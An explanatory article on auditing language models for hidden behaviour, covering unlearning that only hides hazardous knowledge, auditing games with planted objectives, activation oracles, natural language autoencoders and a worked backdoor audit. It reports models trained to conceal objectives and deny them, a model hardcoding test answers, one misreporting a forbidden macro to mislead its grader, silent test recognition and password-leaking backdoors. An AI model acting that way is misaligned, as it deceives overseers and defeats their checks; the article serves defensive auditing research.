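Shone and Dunlap examined 23 publicly available models after unlearning. They used the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. According to 凤凰网, some models scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

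The wording of the answers could explain some of this, because a model never trained on the subject may still favor the right answer if it sounds more plausible. Running the same test on such a model would show how much. But Shone and Dunlap also examined the models' internals and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

They compare one kind of hiding to a backdoor, because text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's normal computation. In other models, the answer seems to form normally before the last part of the network suppresses it. The methods that scored best on the ordinary test produced the backdoor-like kind, so an auditor who ranked methods by that score alone would have preferred some that only hid the knowledge.

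Tests of model outputs also support this. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which a model appeared to have forgotten information when given standard tests, but revealed it when the researchers varied the questions and prompts. They recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

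How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. If users can only send prompts to a company's server, blocking dangerous answers is useful, and the company can monitor attempts to get round the block. If the weights are public, users can change them, so hidden knowledge remains a risk.

To judge a claim that knowledge has gone, an auditor should:

- compare the model with its version before unlearning and, if possible, with a similar model that never saw the dangerous material
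- test the same facts with several question formats, measuring the probability of the right answer as well as the model's choice
- use lenses and probes to check whether the answer appears at intermediate layers
- check whether the difference between the versions is a loss of stored information or a new mechanism that suppresses it
- test related harmless knowledge, which a real removal may also damage

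The lookup view suggests a more direct approach of finding and editing the parts of the weights that encode a subject. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes separating a model's parameters into components, editing the ones that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and putting the result back into the model. Auditors should run the same tests on a model edited this way, since parts that the search missed may still be enough to produce an answer.

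### Why passing tests may reveal little about untested inputs

Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in ten million. The chance that 100,000 random test prompts include at least one such prompt is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.01

So the tests have a 99% chance of finding nothing. The auditor would need about 30 million prompts to have a 95% chance of finding the behaviour. If users send the model 100 million prompts a day, they will encounter it about ten times in that day.

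This calculation holds whatever the model computes, but the lookup view makes the problem worse by weakening the assumption that inputs behave alike. Suppose a model handles 10,000 kinds of request with 50 general rules that each cover 200 kinds. Testing 500 kinds at random will almost certainly test every rule, because the chance of missing any particular one is about 0.98^500, or 0.004%. If the model instead has a separate entry for each kind, the same tests leave 95% of the entries untested, and a refusal on one kind of request is little evidence of how the model will respond to another.

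Real models fall between these cases, and an auditor can estimate where by holding back whole categories for testing. If a model refuses requests that resemble its safety training but complies when the same request appears in an unfamiliar language or format, its refusals probably depend on fairly narrow patterns. Good results across many unfamiliar categories would be evidence of a more general mechanism, but they could not rule out a single exception someone had deliberately added.

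The lookup view therefore favours methods that do not depend on sending the right prompt, such as searching the weights directly. Benz and colleagues' tool includes an index of the tokens that each MLP value promotes, so an auditor can search for a word and find the values that promote it without knowing what activates them. This works best in later layers, where values are easier to decode. It will miss behaviour that depends on many small contributions.

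An auditor can also compare the weights of two versions of a model. ROME changes one matrix by adding the product of two vectors, so the difference between the old and new matrices has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same vector. The auditor could identify this kind of edit immediately and read off the direction it writes. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices at once and is harder to interpret, though Shone and Dunlap's comparisons of individual neurons help find behaviours planted by fine-tuning.

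Auditors can also try to trace behaviour to the training data. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as a function of its training examples. Each training step adds to the layer's matrix the product of a correction vector e and the input x that the layer received. After training, the output for a new input x is

Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ (xₜ · x)

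where W₀ is the starting matrix and t runs over the training examples. This is again a table, whose keys are past inputs and whose values are the corrections they caused. The largest terms identify the examples that contributed most to this layer's output. (The formula applies equally to a network that has learned a general procedure, so it isn't evidence for the lookup view.)

The exact method requires storing every training input to a matrix, which is impractical for a large model. With 10 trillion training tokens and inputs of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, the inputs to a single matrix would take up about 80 petabytes. Auditors have to use approximate methods or search the training text for suspicious phrases, and both require the developer to share the data. A text search finds only phrases the auditor thinks to look for, while an approximate method needs an example of the suspicious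 output to trace back to the training data.

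## Choosing and combining tools: results from audits of models with planted behaviour

Auditing tools are hard to compare on real models because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. If a tool finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether it missed something. They therefore compare tools in auditing games, where one team trains a model to have a hidden trait and other people or AI agents look for it without knowing what it is. The first team usually also trains the model to deny the trait, because the game would be too easy if the model admitted it when asked.

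Planted traits may be easier to find than traits that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable subset of a model's representations. In that work, an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than prompting alone did. A trait that emerges over months of training could be more diffuse. Failing an auditing game should therefore count against a tool more than passing counts in its favour. A tool that misses a behaviour trained in with thousands of examples will probably miss a weaker one too. There are exceptions, because a model may not have been trained to deny a trait it acquired by accident.

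### The model that flatters its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They used the model that adds chocolate to recipes, which other researchers later studied with the J-lens and attribution graphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired this trait. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). Some were harmless, like the preference for chocolate, but one was a bias against advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this.

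If the model also acts on the remaining five biases, it is exploiting what it learned about its grader rather than repeating 47 separate habits. An auditor who reports only the chocolate habit has missed the cause of the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to rank tools, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the audit. Results may also depend on the trait. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

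*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, and the agent succeeded. In another example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agent succeeded when its sparse autoencoder had trained on the documents about the invented study, and failed when it had not. The autoencoder may have worked partly as a way to search the training data for text that revealed the behaviour, and an outside auditor often has no access to that data.

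### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour. Two learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model learned to imitate answers with confessions of the behaviour edited out, and the other was also penalised for confessing.

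The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in all but one of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

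| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the model's answer. None of these techniques requires access to the model's activations. They helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

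The five tools that use activations were a logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where their success rate averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. That average includes steering towards honesty, which did about 11 percentage points worse than chat alone; the other four tools averaged about 51%. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same milder training, the five tools made almost no difference. When training had penalised confessions, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone.

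The hardest models to audit were trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing. Success on them averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor doesn't know which kind of training best resembles how a real model acquired its hidden behaviour, so a tool's success on the easy models is weak evidence that it will work on the model under audit.

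One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation in discussions of specific laws. On the easiest version, audits found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder helped, but text completion and prefilling with generated prompts, which need no access to activations, helped more, with 15 successful runs each.

Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. No tool that used activations helped, but the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another when it used user sampling with generated prompts. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how it treated them. The autoencoder, oracle and lens were applied to activations from 50 general questions, so a behaviour that depends on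 who is asking, or on a backdoor trigger, may never have been active.

The scoring is lenient because a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, while an auditor of a real model would have to investigate all ten. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often a tool raises a false alarm on a model without one. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better.

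### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool separately, by giving its output to a model that had already been told about the hidden behaviour and asking whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

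A tool can also divert effort from more useful work. Agents with summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

An agent may have good evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found directly relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

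This gap should make auditors cautious about demonstrations in which the researchers knew the answer, such as the J-lens readings of "reward" and "bias".

### Models that describe activations

*Activation oracles* do not depend on any of the four accounts. An oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo by leading the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed the aim of the game and the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles generalised better after training on more varied tasks, including reconstructing the surrounding text.

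That ability makes oracles hard to test. Suppose an auditor takes an activation from the end of "The capital of France is" and asks the oracle what the model is about to say. The oracle could work out the prompt from the activation and answer "Paris" from its own knowledge, even if the model had not yet computed the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. An auditor can check for it by giving the text to an ordinary language model and asking the same question. If that model answers equally well, the oracle's answer is not evidence of anything beyond the text.

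On AuditBench, the oracle and one of the steering methods were the strongest tools that used activations, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But oracles also invent answers, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own, simple changes to a question's wording raised or lowered scores by about ten points. One oracle, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, replied with an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

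Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the *natural language autoencoder*, an alternative that needs no questions. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under audit. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor produces an estimate ĥ of h from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The trained systems explained 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

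The two models could in principle develop a private code, where the text reconstructs the activation but misleads a human reader. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage on Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the input text. Claims about what the model believes or intends may be less reliable, and there is no direct way to check them.

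Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model that flatters its grader, this time with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without any training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but it did not reliably help them find the cause. (Both autoencoders had trained on generic text that did not mention the invented study.)

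The verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model, so it had already been trained on the documents about the study. It could have named the study from memory instead of reading it in the activation. Either route is useful to an auditor trying to discover a secret, but the difference matters if the auditor wants to claim that the model was thinking about its grader when it wrote a particular answer. Running the same verbaliser on activations from a model without the objective would help distinguish the two routes.

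The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network produced terms about reward-model bias, while one trained two-thirds of the way through produced terms for particular biases but not for the general idea.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with access to everything seemed to assume that the problem came from later training, so they searched mainly there. Those limited to the pretraining data found the study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no further benefit.

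Describing each activation this way takes about 500 tokens, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, possibly including the trigger of a backdoor.

Another approach is to train the suspect model itself to report what it learned from fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that this method, called "introspection adapters" (2026), worked on models that had been fine-tuned in very different ways.

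### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could replace tools that need training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings of their output. These neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but worse than trained classifiers. They are therefore most useful when an auditor knows what to look for but has no labelled examples.

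An auditor can also steer a model with a neuron's output vector. The neuron normally adds this vector only in contexts that activate it, but the auditor can add it in other contexts and observe how the model behaves. Shone and Dunlap found that this changed behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used this to find the neurons behind three kinds of planted behaviour, and to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights:

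- backdoors
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even when they seem unrelated to it

The last two are closer to accidental traits than most planted behaviours are, because the resulting behaviour goes beyond the training examples. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If this holds widely, an auditor could describe the neurons of a public base model once and reuse the descriptions for many models built on it.

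A direction that detects a behaviour may not control it. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect when a model with a backdoor was about to misbehave. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering along a probe direction built from the same six questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. Without the comparison with random directions, an auditor might have attributed any change caused by steering to the probe direction.

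### What developers have used internal tools for

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the reply began, sometimes before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. This is the most convincing published case because the training data provided a different kind of evidence that confirmed the hypothesis.

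In another case, a code tool returned a deliberately wrong answer to a sum, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and relied on it, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the model had detected the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

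The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying example. The model was instructed not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, although the model's written reasoning did not.

The researchers also used the method to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being in a test. As a control, they applied the method to 50 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

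A rule like this needs controls, because even if descriptions wrongly mentioned a test for only one token in a thousand, checking 50 tokens would flag about 5% of responses. Sampling can also miss real cases. On a blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than simply reading the text did, because the model had mentioned its suspicion in only small parts of long responses. The rates are therefore useful for comparing tests but do not measure how often the model believes it is being tested.

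Anthropic's researchers ran these audits on their own models and chose which cases to publish. Taylor's outside assessment is more cautious and describes the more advanced tools as still immature. In January 2026, Anthropic also tested its audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company openly and reported that the methods could catch such a model, though one that hides its sabotage would be a harder test.

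Simple probes may be more practical for monitoring a behaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to get a higher score, and that probes can detect it in real time. This supports using probes to detect known faults that arise in ordinary training. It is weaker evidence that probes would find unknown faults, because the researchers already knew what kind of behaviour they wanted to detect.

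### Matching tools to the accounts

Each account supports using some tools and gives reasons to distrust others. The last column describes results that would count against using that account for the behaviour under audit.

| Account | Tools it favours | Tools it undermines | Check to run first | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Lenses at every layer | Deleting one layer to rule it out, since its neighbours may do the same work | Read the lenses on questions with known intermediate steps | A late layer writes a result that is not a guess about the next token, and later layers need it |
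| Circuits | Path patching and attribution graphs | Layer deletion averaged over ordinary text | Interrupt the proposed circuit in the intact model, on the prompt from the incident | The circuit needs most of the model, or changes with the replacement values |
| Superposition | Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders | Reading neurons one at a time | Replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions and see whether the behaviour persists | Single neurons explain the behaviour as well as learned features do |
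| Lookup | Comparing neurons between versions, and searching weights or training data | Treating good behaviour on tested prompts as evidence about other kinds | Hold back whole categories of prompt | Results carry over to the categories held back |

Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as small as those built from autoencoder features, so an auditor can reasonably try neurons first and train an autoencoder only if the neurons fail. AuditBench suggests that sampling with many generated prompts, which requires no assumptions about how the model computes, should come before either.

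Agreement between two tools is stronger evidence when they can fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two tools wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 1% of clean models, but if their errors have the same source, both could flag as many as 10%. An attribution graph and a list of autoencoder features share a source of error if they use the same dictionary. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their J-lens readings, so a J-lens reading that agrees with such a neuron is not fully independent evidence. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders can also fail in the same way, by producing plausible but made-up explanations.

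### A worked audit of a 32-layer model

Suppose a bank uses a coding agent built on an open model with 32 layers. A contractor fine-tuned the model but has not shared the training data. In one logged session, the agent added a line of code that sent a password to an unknown address. The bank gives an auditor the weights, the logs and the original open model, and asks whether the contractor's version has a backdoor. All the results below are invented.

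1. *Set up comparisons.* The auditor fine-tunes a clean copy of the original model on ordinary code and collects 200 harmless sessions. A colleague plants a different backdoor in each of 20 other copies, leaves one log of each misbehaving, and does not reveal the triggers. The auditor will put these copies through the same procedure to see how often it works. Before starting, the auditor writes down what would count as a finding. This step assumes none of the four accounts.

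2. *Reproduce the incident.* In 100 reruns of the session, the contractor's model leaks the password 92 times, while the original model and the clean copy never do. Removing parts of the prompt shows that the leak depends on the name of one software library. If the original model had leaked too, the likely cause would be a malicious instruction in the session's text, not the fine-tuning. If the leak had never recurred, the auditor would have no trigger and would have to rely more on the next two steps. This step also assumes none of the accounts.

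3. *Sample widely.* A second model writes several hundred varied prompts for text completion and user sampling. If the outputs repeatedly put the library's name next to passwords, they may resemble the contractor's training data. If nothing turns up, the auditor's suspicion should hardly change, because these methods did poorly on the hardest AuditBench models. No account is necessary here either.

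4. *Compare neurons.* With 14,336 neurons in each layer, the model has 458,752. The auditor ranks them by how much they differ from the original, beyond the differences in the clean copy, and 60 neurons in layers 11 to 14 stand out. This relies on the lookup view, at least to the extent that a few entries carry the behaviour. If no neurons stood out, the change could be in the attention weights or spread over many neurons, and the auditor would try a crosscoder, which relies on the superposition view.

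5. *Read intermediate predictions.* The auditor applies the logit lens and the J-lens at every layer, with the library's name in the prompt and with another name in its place. With the trigger, "password" enters the top 25 tokens at layer 14. It does so there in only 3 of the 200 harmless sessions. Interpreting these readings as a developing guess relies on the refinement view. If "password" had appeared at layer 5, the 60 neurons could not have been its source, because they come later, and the auditor would search the earlier layers.

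6. *Collect descriptions.* The auditor runs a natural language autoencoder on the tokens around the trigger and on matching tokens from harmless sessions. This relies on no account, but the descriptions may be false, so they serve only to suggest further tests. If several mention a date, for example, the auditor changes the date in the prompt and measures the leak again.

7. *Intervene.* The auditor replaces the 60 neurons' activations with those from the prompt that names a different library, and the leak rate falls from 92% to 4%. As a null comparison, the auditor does the same with 99 random sets of 60 neurons from the same layers, matched for activation. None of them lowers the rate below 85%, so a result this strong would come up by luck at most about once in 100 times. This step tests a claim of the circuit view, that particular parts produce the behaviour. If the rate had fallen only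 to 60%, another route or self-repair could explain the rest, and the auditor would use path patching to look for attention heads to ablate at the same time. The auditor also has the altered model write complete programs, since Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

8. *Look for other triggers.* The auditor collects text that strongly activates the 60 neurons and tests whether any of it causes a leak, then repeats the sampling on the altered model. This assumes that another trigger would use some of the same neurons or produce similar outputs, which may be wrong.

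### What the final report may claim

The auditor can report that the library's name makes the contractor's model leak passwords in this kind of session, at the measured rate, and that neither the original model nor the clean copy leaks them. The auditor can also report that, in the tested prompts, the leak depends heavily on the 60 neurons. Behavioural evidence, a comparison of weights and an intervention with a null comparison support these claims. The lens reading adds a little support, but the report should mention the descriptions only as the source of ideas that other tests confirmed.

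The evidence does not show that the contractor planted the backdoor on purpose, since the training data could have contained malicious code from someone else. It also does not show that disabling the 60 neurons is a safe repair. The study of unlearning found that unlearning can suppress knowledge without removing it, and a different prompt might trigger the same behaviour through other parts of the model.

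An auditor who claims that the model has no other backdoor should state how uncertain that claim is. Suppose the procedure found 14 of the colleague's 20 backdoors, or 70%. With so few copies, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%. The auditor also had a log of the misbehaviour for those copies but would not have one for a second backdoor, so the auditor should repeat the test without the logs. If that test also finds 14 of 20, and the auditor initially put the chance of a second backdoor at 20%, finding none lowers that chance to about 7%, or to between 3% and 12% across the interval. These estimates apply only to backdoors like the ones the colleague planted.

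The auditor should also report how much of the model's activity they read. Describing 50 tokens in each of 200 sessions, at one layer, would produce about 5 million tokens of descriptions. If the sessions averaged 5,000 tokens and the model had 32 layers, the descriptions would cover only 1% of the tokens at that layer, or about 0.03% of the residual stream states in those sessions.
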